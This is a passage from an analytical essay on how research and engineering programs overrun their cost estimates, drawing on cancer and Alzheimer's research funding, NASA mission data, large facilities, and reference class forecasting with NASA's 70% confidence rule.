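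Biden relaunched the program as president in 2022 with a goal that was much better because it had a number, a date and a starting point. The goal was to cut the age-adjusted death rate by at least half within 25 years, which requires an average fall of 2.7% a year. The rate fell 34% between 1991 and 2023, or 1.3% a year, and at that pace it would be only 28% lower by 2047. From 2016 to 2019 it fell by about 2.3% a year, a pace that would make it 44% lower by 2047.

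A Canadian study of the same goal reached a similar result. *Shooting for the Moon* (Banik, Ruan and colleagues) estimates that existing measures can prevent around 30% of cancer deaths in Canada by 2050, against a goal of 50%. The American goal is therefore still possible in 2026 but needs faster progress than the long-run trend. *Latest ACS Cancer Statistics Report Outlines Notable Gains, Remaining Gaps* (Doherty, 2026) reports concern that federal research cuts and barriers to health insurance could slow that progress. No one has estimated the goal's total cost, so there will be no cost estimate to check even if the goal is met.

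### The 2025 goal for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's research is a clearer test because its official goal had a deadline and supporters named a budget for reaching it. The 2012 US national plan aimed to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025. The Alzheimer's Association, a charity that lobbies for research money, said leading experts believed that meeting that goal would take at least $2 billion a year.

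The association did not explain in that statement how the experts arrived at $2 billion. The figure is a yearly rate, like the cancer panel's budget, and has no list of tasks. Planning later improved. The NIH set 171 research milestones for the treatment goal, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, the association's lobbying arm. Congress also told the NIH to estimate each year how much extra money it needed to reach the goal, and the National Institute on Aging calls these estimates professional judgment budgets.

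At first, researchers could blame a lack of money. In 2012 the NIH spent only about $500 million on Alzheimer's disease. Medical Xpress (2014) quotes researchers who called inadequate funding "the single most important impediment" to the goal. Congress raised the total to nearly $1 billion in December 2015 by adding $350 million, which the Alzheimer's Impact Movement calls the largest increase ever. The budget was still under $1.4 billion in 2017, according to the Alzheimer's Association. It passed $2 billion in fiscal 2019 and has since risen to more than $3.8 billion.

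From 2012 to 2025 the NIH spent roughly $30 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias, slightly more than the $28 billion it would have spent at the recommended rate of $2 billion a year. But much of the money came late. By the end of 2018 researchers had received about $6.5 billion, less than half of the $14 billion they would have had at that rate.

By 2025 American doctors could prescribe two drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease, lecanemab and donanemab. Both are antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and are meant only for people in the early stages of the disease. Their makers tested each drug against a placebo in more than 1,700 people for about a year and a half. The results below use an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse.

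| Drug | Decline on placebo | Decline on the drug | Difference | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1.66 points | 1.21 points | 0.45 points | 27% |
| Donanemab, all participants | 2.42 points | 1.72 points | 0.70 points | 29% |

If decline is steady, either drug delayed it by about five months over 18 months of treatment. Many doctors doubt that patients or families would notice a difference of half a point, although the gain could grow with longer treatment. Brain scans showed swelling in about one in eight people on lecanemab and one in four on donanemab. Most had no symptoms, but a few participants died.

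Neither drug stops the disease, and by the end of 2025 no trial had shown that any drug prevents it. On a generous reading of "effectively treat", researchers had partly met the treatment half of the goal.

The experts can still defend their figure. They said that $2 billion a year was necessary, not that it was enough, so a program that spent more and failed doesn't prove them wrong. They can also say that money arriving in 2019 had little chance of producing a new drug by 2025, since drug development usually takes more than a decade. Both points are fair, but a legislator who heard "at least $2 billion" alongside a date would naturally and wrongly take it as the price of meeting that date.

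The claim that money was the main obstacle looks weaker. Companies paid for both the first large trial of lecanemab, which began in 2012, and the decisive one, which began in March 2019. Public money had supported much of the science behind the drug, but most of the increase in public funding came too late to have produced it. Nobody can yet tell whether the extra billions will produce results in the 2030s.

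Requests have also kept growing. According to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, NIH scientists wanted about $113 million more even after the budget had passed $3.8 billion. The Alzheimer's Association's *Senate Appropriations Committee Approves $100 Million Increase for Alzheimer's Research* (2025) reports that a Senate committee approved another $100 million in July 2025. There may be good uses for all of it, but $2 billion seems to have been an ambitious next step for the budget rather than an estimate of what success would cost.

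### What to report when there is no final cost

Nobody can calculate a cost ratio for either program, because the work is unfinished and the planners never estimated its total cost. Dividing the money spent by the budget would only show how closely Congress followed the request. For cancer from 1972 to 1976, that gives 0.81 to 0.95, which looks like good cost control but does not measure what a cure would cost.

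A funder can still learn a lot from how much has been spent, how much of the goal has been reached, and whether researchers are still following their original plan.

| | Cancer | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Conquest of cancer; 1976 in the resolution, no date in the act | Prevention and effective treatment by 2025 |
| Money requested | $400 million in 1972, rising to $800 million to $1 billion in 1976 | At least $2 billion a year |
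| Spending to date | About $180 billion, 1972 to 2025 | About $30 billion, 2012 to 2025 |
| Share of the goal reached | Death rate about 29% below 1971 | Early decline slowed by over a quarter; no proven prevention |
| Route | Changed greatly | Approved drugs follow the original route; research has broadened |

The share of the goal achieved needs a measure that everyone accepts before the work begins, or supporters will choose whichever one has improved most. The share also can't be used to calculate the cost of the rest. If $180 billion bought a 29% fall in the cancer death rate, division gives about $620 billion for a fall of 100%. That figure would be meaningless, because much of the decline came from people giving up cigarettes, and the remaining cancers are often the ones researchers understand least. Estimating the remaining cost requires a model of how hard an unsolved problem might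 be.

Money spent on an abandoned approach is a poor guide to the cost of its replacement. In 1971 many cancer researchers expected to find viruses that caused human cancers. McKenzie reports that Congress intended most of the $50 million increase for fiscal 1971 to fund that search. Three years later outside reviewers accepted the reasons for studying viruses but criticized the aim of developing vaccines, because scientists knew too little about how the disease worked to copy the success against polio. The reviewers also thought open competition among more laboratories would have achieved much more.

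The virus research proved useful in a way its planners had not expected. In 1976 researchers studying a chicken virus found that its cancer-causing gene was a copy of a normal gene in healthy cells. Researchers turned to studying how such genes go wrong, and drug companies later developed medicines that target the faulty ones. Viruses cause some human cancers, and vaccines now prevent most cervical cancer, but viruses are not the general cause many people had hoped to find. Even a careful estimate in 1971 of the cost of a cancer vaccine would have covered the wrong work.

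### Whether the money was well spent

The cancer program looks like a good investment regardless of how accurate its forecasts were. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so $310 billion of research in today's prices would pay for itself if it prevented 31,000 deaths, less than 1% of the 4.8 million cancer deaths averted since 1991. People who avoid dying of cancer are often old and will die of something else, so suppose each averted death is worth only a tenth as much. Research would then have to account for about 6% of the total, and better treatment alone probably accounts for well over that. Companies and foreign governments also paid for some of the treatments, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.

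The case for Alzheimer's research rests more on hope. The disease cost the United States $259 billion in 2017, according to the Alzheimer's Association, so a $3.8 billion annual research budget equals about five days of that cost. A treatment that delayed dementia by even one year could repay the whole budget many times over. The current drugs may not save money, because lecanemab went on sale at $26,500 a year and patients also need infusions and repeated brain scans.

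These arguments concern what the results are worth, so a program can be an excellent use of money even if its supporters had no idea what success would cost. But the same reasoning can justify almost any budget for a terrible disease, so a funder should ask what else the money could have done.

Cancer spending in the 1970s grew partly at the expense of other medical research. Rettig shows that the NCI's share of the money for the NIH's research institutes rose from 20% in 1971 to 35% in 1976. Over the same years, the budget of the institute most closely tied to basic biology grew from $160 million to $187 million, a cut of about 17% after inflation. Several witnesses had told the Senate in 1971 that discoveries about cancer were likely to come from unrelated research. If they were right, some of the research that lost funding might have helped to cure cancer.

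## Collecting many cases: overruns in space missions and large facilities

The programs discussed so far are a poor basis for predicting the next overrun. Even when the estimate and the final cost cover roughly the same work, the final cost ranges from about equal to the estimate for the Human Genome Project to 4.7 times the estimate for the atomic bomb. People remember these programs because they were important, expensive or troubled, and tend to forget ordinary ones, such as a weather satellite that cost 10% more than planned.

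Stories about single projects also make the causes of overruns look clearer than they were. *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, a paper by the cost analysts Prince and Smart about NASA's worst overruns, warns that people simplify the past until its outcomes seem inevitable. It lists the explanations for NASA's cost growth given in studies from the 1970s to the 2000s. Six of them, including poor early definition, optimistic estimates and unworkable schedules, appear in all four decades, so knowing the usual explanations evidently did not stop the overruns.

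A collection of many projects can show how often overruns of each size occur. To be useful, it needs a rule for including projects that does not depend on how they turned out. It should also include canceled projects and use the same kind of starting estimate, scope and prices throughout. No published collection meets all of these conditions.

### What 112 NASA missions cost

*The Portfolio Effect And The Free Lunch*, a 2009 conference paper by Christian Smart, compared the initial budgets and final costs of 112 NASA projects, mostly missions but also a few components such as rocket stages. Average cost growth was 53.0%, and the median was 32.1%. Growth ranged from −25.2% for a lighter Space Shuttle fuel tank to 385% for the Hubble Space Telescope. Fourteen projects came in under budget, two matched their budgets exactly, and 17 cost more than twice as much as planned.

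The average is so much higher than the median because costs can rise much further than they can fall. A mission can't finish more than 100% under budget, and none finished more than about 25% under, but growth can exceed 100% or even 300%. The 17 missions whose costs more than doubled account for at least a third of the sum of all 112 growth percentages. The median therefore better describes a typical mission, but an agency paying for many missions of similar size should expect total growth closer to the average.

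Smart found that a lognormal distribution fitted the results well, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. This shape often arises when many independent factors multiply each other, as when one problem raises the cost by 10% and the next raises the new total by 30%. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). The mean is higher than the median, and the gap widens as σ increases.

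The lognormal fit is less certain for the largest overruns. An earlier study by Smart, of 40 missions, favored a power law, which makes extreme overruns more likely, but with 112 missions the power law predicted too many of them. Prince and Smart later used 132 projects, with average growth of 56.2% and a median of 35.1%, and had to give the lognormal curve a heavier tail to fit the worst cases. A few projects can change the estimated risk of an extreme overrun, though the median has barely moved.

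Smart's figure for the spread of costs also seems too high. He puts the standard deviation of a project's final cost at about 100% of its average. He subtracted 0.7 from every cost ratio to make the lognormal curve fit, then applied a spread suited to those reduced ratios to whole project costs. In the larger data set, the cost ratios have a standard deviation of 0.825 and an average of 1.562, which gives a spread of 53%. The difference matters when a project exceeds a budget that had a 70% chance of being enough. In Smart's table, the average further cost is 89% of that budget if the spread is 100%, but only 39% if it is 50%.

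### How a later baseline shrinks the overrun

Other collections give different averages, partly because they include different projects and measure growth from different starting points. Bitten, Emmons and Freaner studied 40 NASA science missions in *Using Historical NASA Cost and Schedule Growth*, measuring from the first project budget submitted. They found average growth of 26.9% and a median of 16.1%, about half of Smart's figures. Their sample does not include Hubble or any rocket stages. The first budgets also included reserves, which averaged about 18% in the 18 missions for which the researchers could find the amount, so the growth was in addition to those reserves.

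The same projects can look over or under budget depending on the starting point. Prince and Smart report that the costs of 13 recent NASA missions grew by an average of 23.9% from the review of their requirements. Measured from NASA's later formal baseline, the same missions finished an average of 2.7% under budget. Most of the growth happened before NASA set that baseline, so an agency that publishes only the second figure can truthfully say its missions keep to their budgets while leaving out most of the growth.

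Resetting the baseline during development has a similar effect. GAO's latest assessment of NASA, from July 2026, lists four projects that have both an original and a replacement baseline.

| Project | Original life-cycle estimate | Latest estimate | Growth from original baseline | Growth from latest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion crew capsule | $11.28 billion | $14.76 billion | 31% | 7% |
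| NISAR radar satellite | $867 million | $1,174 million | 35% | 5% |
| Low-boom supersonic aircraft | $582 million | $902 million | 55% | 8% |
| Solar electric propulsion | $336 million | $402 million | 20% | 5% |

GAO's main totals avoid this problem by using original baselines. Across the 18 projects it counted as in development, costs had grown by $4.7 billion, or 16% of the original $28.7 billion. Orion accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase, and the combined cost of the other 17 projects had grown by 6%. In its 2025 assessment, GAO also found that almost half of all overruns since 2009 came from three of 53 projects.

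But most of the 18 projects were unfinished, and some had only just received their baselines. NASA completed four during the review (Orion, NISAR, the supersonic aircraft and the IMAP probe). Their development costs had grown by an average of 40%, compared with 4% for the other 14. Four projects are too few to show how far the rest will go over budget, but a young project has had little time to do so. Averaging its 0% cost growth with the results of finished projects makes the estimates for the whole group look more accurate than they are likely to be.

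This problem dates from the start of the series. An early GAO report, summarized in the National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, found that development costs had grown by an average of 13% in ten troubled projects. But the projects' baselines were only two or three years old, and in some cases much of the growth had come before the latest baseline.

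### Flyvbjerg's data on large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg has the largest collection. His 2023 book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*, uses data on more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, the oldest from 1910. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business, 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than 1% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits.

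The review gives the mean overrun as 62%, but in the book's table that figure is for buildings. The means for other fields include 1% for solar power, 16% for roads, 53% for defense, 60% for aerospace, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. Flyvbjerg measures from the final go-ahead and removes inflation. Both choices make overruns smaller than if he measured from the first public estimate in current dollars.

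The aerospace mean is close to Smart's 53%, which makes it somewhat less likely that either is an accident of its sample, although the two samples may share some projects. The full data set is not public, so outsiders can't check how projects got into it or whether well-documented failures were more likely to be included.

In information technology, the mean overrun is a poor guide to how an ordinary project turns out. According to strategy+business, 18% of IT projects had overruns above 50%, and those overruns averaged 447%. These projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the mean overrun for all IT projects, which is 73%, so the other 82% must have finished about 9% under budget on average. A manager who had run only projects from that 82% could believe that IT estimates were too cautious.

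### How error grows with novelty

The oldest large study suggests that one average error would not fit all new technology. Marshall and Meckling's work on military equipment, which the RAND Corporation first issued in 1959, found cost ratios more than twice as high for large technical advances as for small ones. However, experts rated the size of each advance, and knowing which projects had gone badly may have influenced their ratings.

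*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a later RAND study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), used more specific measures. They studied 44 plants, many of them the first of their kind, that processed chemicals, oil, minerals and other materials. They collected 106 cost estimates made at different stages and removed the effects of inflation and changes in scope. They then looked for features of the plants that predicted the ratio of each estimate to the final cost.

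Five variables explained 83% of the variation. They were the share of the plant's cost that came from technology unproven in commercial use, trouble with impurities, the number of linked process steps, how complete the estimate was, and how much site and engineering work had been done. Each additional 10 percentage points of unproven technology lowered the estimate by about 3% of the final cost. Suppose the estimate for a conventional plant was 95% of its final cost, a cost ratio of 1.05. If half the plant's cost came from unproven technology, the estimate would be about 80% of the final cost, a ratio of 1.25.

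Poor project definition had a larger effect. Estimates based on the least thorough site and engineering work were lower than those based on the most thorough by about 24% of the final cost, or 38% if the process was still in research and development. Much of the overrun that seems to come from novelty therefore comes from estimating early. Novelty and early estimates usually occur together, since nobody can draw detailed plans for a process that does not yet work, but a funder can improve definition by paying for design work before approving the rest of the project.

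New plants also produced less than planned. More than half missed their production targets in the second six months after startup, and each new process step cut output by about 10% of design capacity. Ratios of actual to estimated cost don't include this shortfall. If a plant costs 25% more than estimated and runs at 70% of capacity, its cost per unit of capacity in use is 1.8 times the estimate.

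Space missions show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Bitten and colleagues found that instrument problems, the largest source of growth within the projects' control, delayed 18 of the 40 missions they studied. Instruments are often the newest part of a science spacecraft. Prince and Smart found no correlation between a mission's estimated cost and its percentage overrun.

Predicting which missions will have very large overruns is much harder than finding an average pattern. Prince and Smart built a statistical model from the initial cost and schedule, technical complexity and a few other features of 69 missions. It identified 7 of the 17 missions that more than doubled in cost (41%, not the "slightly less than 60%" given in the paper) and wrongly flagged 11 others. Of the missions it flagged, 39% more than doubled in cost, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The model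 is therefore some help in deciding which projects to examine closely, but not accurate enough for deciding which to reject.

Like Marshall and Meckling's study, the later studies leave out programs without a known method. Chemists could describe the process used in even the pioneer plants, and engineers could draw the spacecraft for the missions.

### Four facilities, from canceled to nearly on budget

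The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator planned for a 54-mile ring under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987, when the estimate was $4.4 billion. After engineers redesigned the magnets, the Energy Department adopted a cost baseline of about $8.25 billion in 1991. By 1993, federal auditors expected the total to exceed $11 billion. Congress canceled the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and crews had dug about 14 miles of tunnel.

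The James Webb Space Telescope had a similar cost increase but was not canceled. Prince and Smart describe a meeting in the 1990s at which NASA told Prince and others to show how it could build and launch a successor to Hubble for $1 billion. Developing Hubble had cost more than $3.3 billion in 1996 dollars, and the new telescope would be larger and more complex. The group nevertheless wrote that its estimated costs were "realistic and conservative". NASA set a baseline of $4.96 billion in 2009, raised it to $8.84 billion in 2011 and to $9.66 billion in 2018, and launched the telescope in December 2021.

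Webb cost 1.9, 1.1 or 1.0 times its estimate, depending on the baseline. Flyvbjerg and Gardner put the overrun at 450%, which implies a starting estimate of less than $2 billion, made long before the first formal baseline. That early figure is the right one for judging what NASA told itself, but senior officials had handed it down as a target, and the estimators' job was to defend it.

LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect ripples in space called gravitational waves, is often cited as a project that kept to its budget. Its supporters asked Congress for about $211 million in 1991. New managers revised the plan in 1994, with a construction budget of $292 million, and finished close to it. The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found no gravitational waves. The National Science Foundation paid about $205 million for more sensitive detectors, called Advanced LIGO, which were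 completed on budget in 2015 and made the first detection that September.

Advanced LIGO is the best example here of an accurate estimate, and its builders could work from a running observatory and years of prototypes. But the budgets for both sets of detectors covered only equipment. LIGO's construction managers did their job well, yet the original $292 million was not the full cost of finding gravitational waves.

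The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which will study dark energy and planets around other stars, is NASA's strongest recent candidate. According to GAO, its original baseline was $3.93 billion, with a launch by October 2026. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, NASA raised the cost commitment to $4.32 billion and moved the launch commitment to May 2027. Aerospace America's *NASA launches Roman telescope, slated to probe large swaths of cosmos* (2026) reports that the telescope launched on August 30, ahead of both dates. NASA (2026) reports that its instruments were aligned by November 13 in preparation for science.

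Roman's committed cost is 10% above the original baseline. The final figure may be lower, since the telescope launched nine months before the committed date and the project reported a lower development estimate in January, which NASA had not yet finalized. In 2010, astronomers recommended a much cheaper mission with a smaller mirror, at about $1.6 billion. NASA enlarged the design after a US intelligence agency donated a 2.4-meter telescope, so much of the increase before the baseline reflects a change of scope.

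| Project | Early figure | Formal baseline | Final or latest cost | Ratio to early figure | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | $4.4 billion, 1987 | $8.25 billion, 1991 | Over $11 billion expected when canceled | Over 2.5 | Over 1.3 |
| Webb | $1 billion, 1990s | $4.96 billion, 2009 | $9.66 billion | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| LIGO, first detectors | $211 million, 1991 | $292 million, 1994 | About $292 million | 1.4 | 1.0 |
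| Roman | $1.6 billion, 2010 | $3.93 billion, 2020 | $4.32 billion | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The ratios to the early figures overstate estimating error because they include inflation and design changes. Still, all four projects grew substantially before anyone set the baseline that later reports use. LIGO and Roman were near their budgets in that their managers kept to a mature plan, but this doesn't show that the figures first used to win support were accurate.

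### How canceled projects distort the record

The Super Collider has no final cost, so a study of completed projects would leave it out and miss a cost ratio of at least 2.5. Treating the $2 billion spent as the final cost would be worse, because the project would look more than 50% under budget. Officials often cancel projects because their costs have risen, so studies limited to completed projects tend to miss some of the worst cases.

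Bitten and colleagues mention two missions, FAME and VCL, that NASA canceled over cost growth and that are not in their sample of 40. If both had been completed with 150% cost growth, the highest in the sample, average growth would have been 33% instead of 27%. The median would hardly have changed, which is another reason to report it.

The same paper later deliberately excludes more of the large overruns. To recommend reserves for future missions, it leaves out every mission with growth above 40%, on the grounds that such missions began with unrealistic plans. This removes 14 of the 32 missions with flexible launch dates. Expected growth in the remaining 18 is 14%, compared with an average of 33% for all 32. The lower figure is useful only to a planner who can tell in advance that a plan is realistic, and the planners of the 14 excluded missions presumably thought their plans were realistic.

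Some projects also become too expensive before they have a baseline. NASA began closing down Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring rocks back from Mars, after the White House called it unaffordable. According to GAO, a simplified version might have cost just under $11 billion. The mission had not finished its preliminary design, so tables of cost growth from baseline will never include it.

NASA was late to set a cost baseline for Mobile Launcher 2, a tower for launching Moon rockets. In 2019 it gave the builder, Bechtel, a contract worth $383 million. By the time NASA set the baseline, the estimate was $1.87 billion, including its own costs. GAO's 2026 table therefore lists cost growth of 0%, although GAO calculated that Bechtel's costs could have exceeded what the baseline allowed by more than $100 million. NASA stopped the work in February 2026. Dinner (2026), in *NASA's canceled Artemis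 hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*, reports that NASA's inspector general found very large cost increases in canceled hardware for the lunar program.

Projects are sometimes canceled for reasons other than an overrun. NASA also canceled a project to test electric aircraft engines when its estimated cost had barely changed, and a new government with other priorities may drop a well-run project. The best treatment is to keep canceled projects in the data, using each one's last full estimate as its provisional final cost, and to report the averages with and without them. The last estimate will often be too low, since the project's cost might have grown further.

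A failed mission still has a final cost, so it can look like a success in cost data. In Bitten and colleagues' data, eight missions had a fixed launch window, usually because of the positions of the planets. Their costs grew by 4.5% on average, compared with 32.6% for the others, but two of the eight failed completely, compared with one of the other 32. The sample is small, but the result fits earlier findings that schedule pressure makes failure more likely. Some of the money these missions saved may have been needed for testing.

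A funder's cost per successful project includes the money spent on failures. GAO's annual reports from 2009 to 2026 covered 52 major NASA projects whose development has ended. NASA canceled three of them, and two more failed to reach orbit. If all 52 had cost the same and the canceled ones had spent their full budgets, NASA would have spent 11% more for each of the 47 successes than that project alone cost.

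## Correcting an estimate from the record, and whether correction works

A funder can use records of past overruns to correct a new estimate before approving it. The usual method is reference class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. They argued that planners usually forecast from the details of their own project (the inside view) and neglect how similar projects turned out (the outside view). Bent Flyvbjerg later applied the idea to large construction projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that in 2003 the UK became the first country to require the method for major government projects.

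### The procedure

The forecaster works in four steps.

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of finished projects similar enough to the new one that their estimates probably went wrong in similar ways.
2. Divide each project's final cost by its estimate, and sort the cost ratios from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable. P50 is the budget with a 50% chance of being enough, and P80 is the budget with an 80% chance.
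4. Find the cost ratio that the chosen share of past projects stayed within, and multiply the new estimate by it. The percentage this adds is the uplift.

If half the projects in a class cost no more than 1.4 times their estimates, for example, the P50 uplift is 40%. The forecaster can then adjust for anything that makes the new project safer or riskier than the class. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2018) that such adjustments need hard evidence, because otherwise they reintroduce the original optimism.

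### A $1 billion space mission

Suppose engineers estimate that a new NASA mission will cost $1 billion, and the reference class is the 112 missions that Smart collected. The median cost growth was 32.1%, so the P50 budget is $1.32 billion. Smart's lognormal curve gives budgets for other confidence levels.

The curve describes the cost ratio minus 0.7, so on it no mission costs less than 70% of its initial budget. Subtracting 0.7 from the median ratio of 1.321 leaves 0.621, and subtracting it from the mean ratio of 1.530 leaves 0.830. The mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread, so

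σ² = 2 × ln(0.830 ÷ 0.621) = 0.58, so σ = 0.76.

The budget for any level of confidence is then

$1 billion × (0.7 + 0.621 × e^(0.76z)),

where z comes from a standard table for the bell curve. It is 0 for P50, 0.52 for P70, 0.84 for P80 and 1.28 for P90. For P80, e^(0.76 × 0.84) is about 1.90, and 0.7 + 0.621 × 1.90 is 1.88, so the budget is about $1.9 billion.

The number of missions that doubled in cost provides a check on the curve, because the calculation did not use it directly. The curve gives a 17% chance that a mission costs more than twice its estimate, which would be 19 of the 112 missions, and 17 did. It also predicts that 19 missions would finish under budget, and 14 did. Smart used a slightly larger σ of 0.825, based on where the mean fell among the 112 results. That σ raises the P80 budget only from $1.88 billion to $1.94 billion. It predicts 21 doublings, so 0.76 fits a little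 better.

One mission in five would exceed a P80 budget, and on this curve those missions would cost $2.6 billion on average.

### How the answer changes with the class

Budzier and colleagues applied the method to Switzerland's planned underground stores for nuclear waste. Swiss nuclear operators must estimate the cost of disposal every five years, and the estimate determines how much they pay into state-controlled funds. If it is too low, taxpayers will probably cover the difference, since the operators may no longer exist when the final costs are due. The Swiss Energy Foundation, which paid for the study, had already called for a surcharge of 100%.

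The researchers looked at 77 storage projects and 10 underground research laboratories, but found usable cost data for only 22 stores. They added 194 nuclear power plants to make a class of 216. The P50 uplift for this class, 67%, would raise the Swiss estimate from 8.2 billion francs to about 14 billion, and the P80 uplift, 202%, would raise it to about 25 billion.

They justified combining stores and power plants by finding no statistically significant difference in their overruns. But there were only 11 stores for high-level waste and 11 for less radioactive waste, and with groups that small the tests could miss a sizable difference. The researchers also considered underground mines, which resemble a repository in other ways, but left them out because their overruns were significantly lower.

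| Reference class | Projects | Median overrun | Swiss P50 budget, francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep underground mines | 20 | 0% | 8.2 billion |
| Other underground mines | 11 | 33% | 10.9 billion |
| Stores for high-level waste | 11 | 40% | 11.5 billion |
| Nuclear power plants | 194 | 68% | 13.8 billion |
| Stores for less radioactive waste | 11 | 73% | 14.2 billion |

Excluding the mines was reasonable because the stores' overruns were closer to those of the power plants. But most of the evidence in the final class comes from power plants, and the P80 uplift depends heavily on the plants with the worst overruns.

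The researchers also could not establish how much contingency the old estimates had included. The Swiss planners had allowed 23% for contingency, which would have been enough for 28% of past projects if the old estimates included none, but for 17% if they typically included 10%. A forecaster should therefore check whether the estimate being corrected and the past estimates used to correct it include the same allowances.

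The choice of reference class affects the risk of a very large overrun even more than it affects the median. The next table applies three classes to a $1 billion estimate. The rail figures are Flyvbjerg's, as reported in *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues.

| Reference class | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail projects | $1.4 billion | not given | $1.7 billion |
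| 112 NASA missions | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 216 nuclear projects | $1.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.8 billion |

The typical rail project overran slightly more than the typical NASA mission, but extreme overruns were much less common in rail, a difference that a single average would not show.

The projects in a narrower reference class are more alike, but there are fewer of them. One study of 52 projects, described by Cantarelli and colleagues, found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because the classes became so small. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so some researchers recommend using other projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class. An uplift for alignment would also have to rely on a judgment about which projects are similar enough.

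### NASA's 70% rule

NASA uses a related method, budgeting by confidence level, which it adopted in 2006 according to Bitten and Hunt's *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting*. The first version covered only cost, so an unrealistic schedule could make a budget look safer than it was. NASA now requires a 70% joint confidence level, which means a 70% chance that the project will meet both its budget and its launch date.

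To find that level, analysts build a computer model of the project's tasks, costs and risks. They run it thousands of times, varying the costs and delays at random, and count how many runs finish within both the budget and the schedule.

A mission is less likely to meet both its budget and its schedule than to meet either one. If cost and schedule were unrelated, a 70% chance of meeting each would give a 49% chance of meeting both. But missions that run late also tend to go over budget, and Smart found a correlation of 0.715 between cost growth and schedule growth in 48 missions. With that correlation and bell-shaped uncertainty, the chance of meeting both is about 59%. Raising it to 70% requires about a 79% chance of meeting each.

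NASA gives the project manager enough for a 50% chance of success, and headquarters keeps the rest of the budget for projects that get into trouble. Considering cost alone, the manager of the $1 billion mission above would get $1.3 billion, and headquarters would hold another $0.3 billion.

Headquarters needs that reserve even if it can move money freely between missions. Ten such missions funded at P50 would have a combined budget of $13.2 billion, but at the average growth rate they would cost $15.3 billion. Smart calculated that NASA would have to fund each mission at about the 75% level to have an 80% chance of covering the combined cost of ten, or at 77% if their costs were moderately correlated. An earlier argument for lower budgets had assumed narrow, symmetrical uncertainty, in which case funding each mission at the 61% level would be enough.

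The main evidence for the 70% rule is a simulation by Bitten and Hunt, who modeled a mix of small, medium and large missions over 20 years, with uncertainty based on past projects. They estimated that NASA had historically budgeted at about the 20% level, which fits Smart's finding that only 16 of 112 missions finished at or under budget.

| Simulated result | Budgeted at 20% | Budgeted at 70% |
|---|---|---|
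| Cost growth over the original plan | 47% | 11% |
| Planned missions launched within 20 years | 69% | 93% |
| Missions breaching a 15% limit on growth | 76% | 23% |

These runs gave projects their full budgets. When budgets were set to have a 70% chance of covering costs, most results were best if projects received only enough for a 40% to 50% chance and headquarters held the rest. But when all the missions were the same size, the best combination was a budget at the 55% level with funding at the 40% level, so 70% is not the right level for every agency. The simulation's main result also follows partly from its assumptions, because larger budgets will always reduce overruns in a model where costs vary as they did in the past.

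Evidence from actual missions is limited. GAO listed four projects as completed in July 2026, all with baselines set while the rule was in force. Only one, the IMAP probe, met its original development cost and launch date. If each project had a 70% chance of doing both, at most one of the four would succeed about 8% of the time. This gives some reason to suspect that the stated confidence levels were too high, but four projects are too few to be sure.

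Confidence levels are also doubtful for a more general reason. Smart notes that project risk analyses usually show a narrower range of costs than past projects do. Suppose a team's own model says that adding 20% to its estimate gives a 70% chance of staying within budget. On the curve for the 112 missions, that budget has only a 39% chance of being enough. The team's confidence level depends on the data behind it, and a list of risks the team can foresee is still an inside view.

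### The dispute over causes

Anyone who applies an uplift assumes that the next estimate will be wrong in much the same way as earlier ones, so it matters why those were too low. Researchers disagree about the reasons, sometimes bitterly.

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) considers whether low cost estimates come from honest mistakes, optimism, or deliberate understatement by people who want their project approved. Its main evidence is 258 transport projects in 20 countries, where average overruns were 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg argues that if honest mistakes were the main cause, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, but nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. Forecasters would also have learned from their mistakes, but estimates did not improve over the 70 years covered.

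Some planners have admitted to understating costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which one planner described repeatedly lowering cost estimates and raising passenger forecasts for a politician who wanted a federal grant. NASA officials put similar pressure on the estimators of the James Webb telescope by giving them a $1 billion target. These accounts show that deliberate understatement happens, but not how common it is. The evidence that optimism causes low estimates is also incomplete, because most experiments tested people on simple tasks outside their profession. Forecasters asked to explain their own errors do not usually mention optimism, though they may not notice it in themselves.

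Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) reject this account in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They attribute overruns mainly to changes in scope and the complexity of large projects, and say there is no evidence that delusion or deception causes them. They also object to the starting point for measuring overruns and argue that the 258 projects are not representative.

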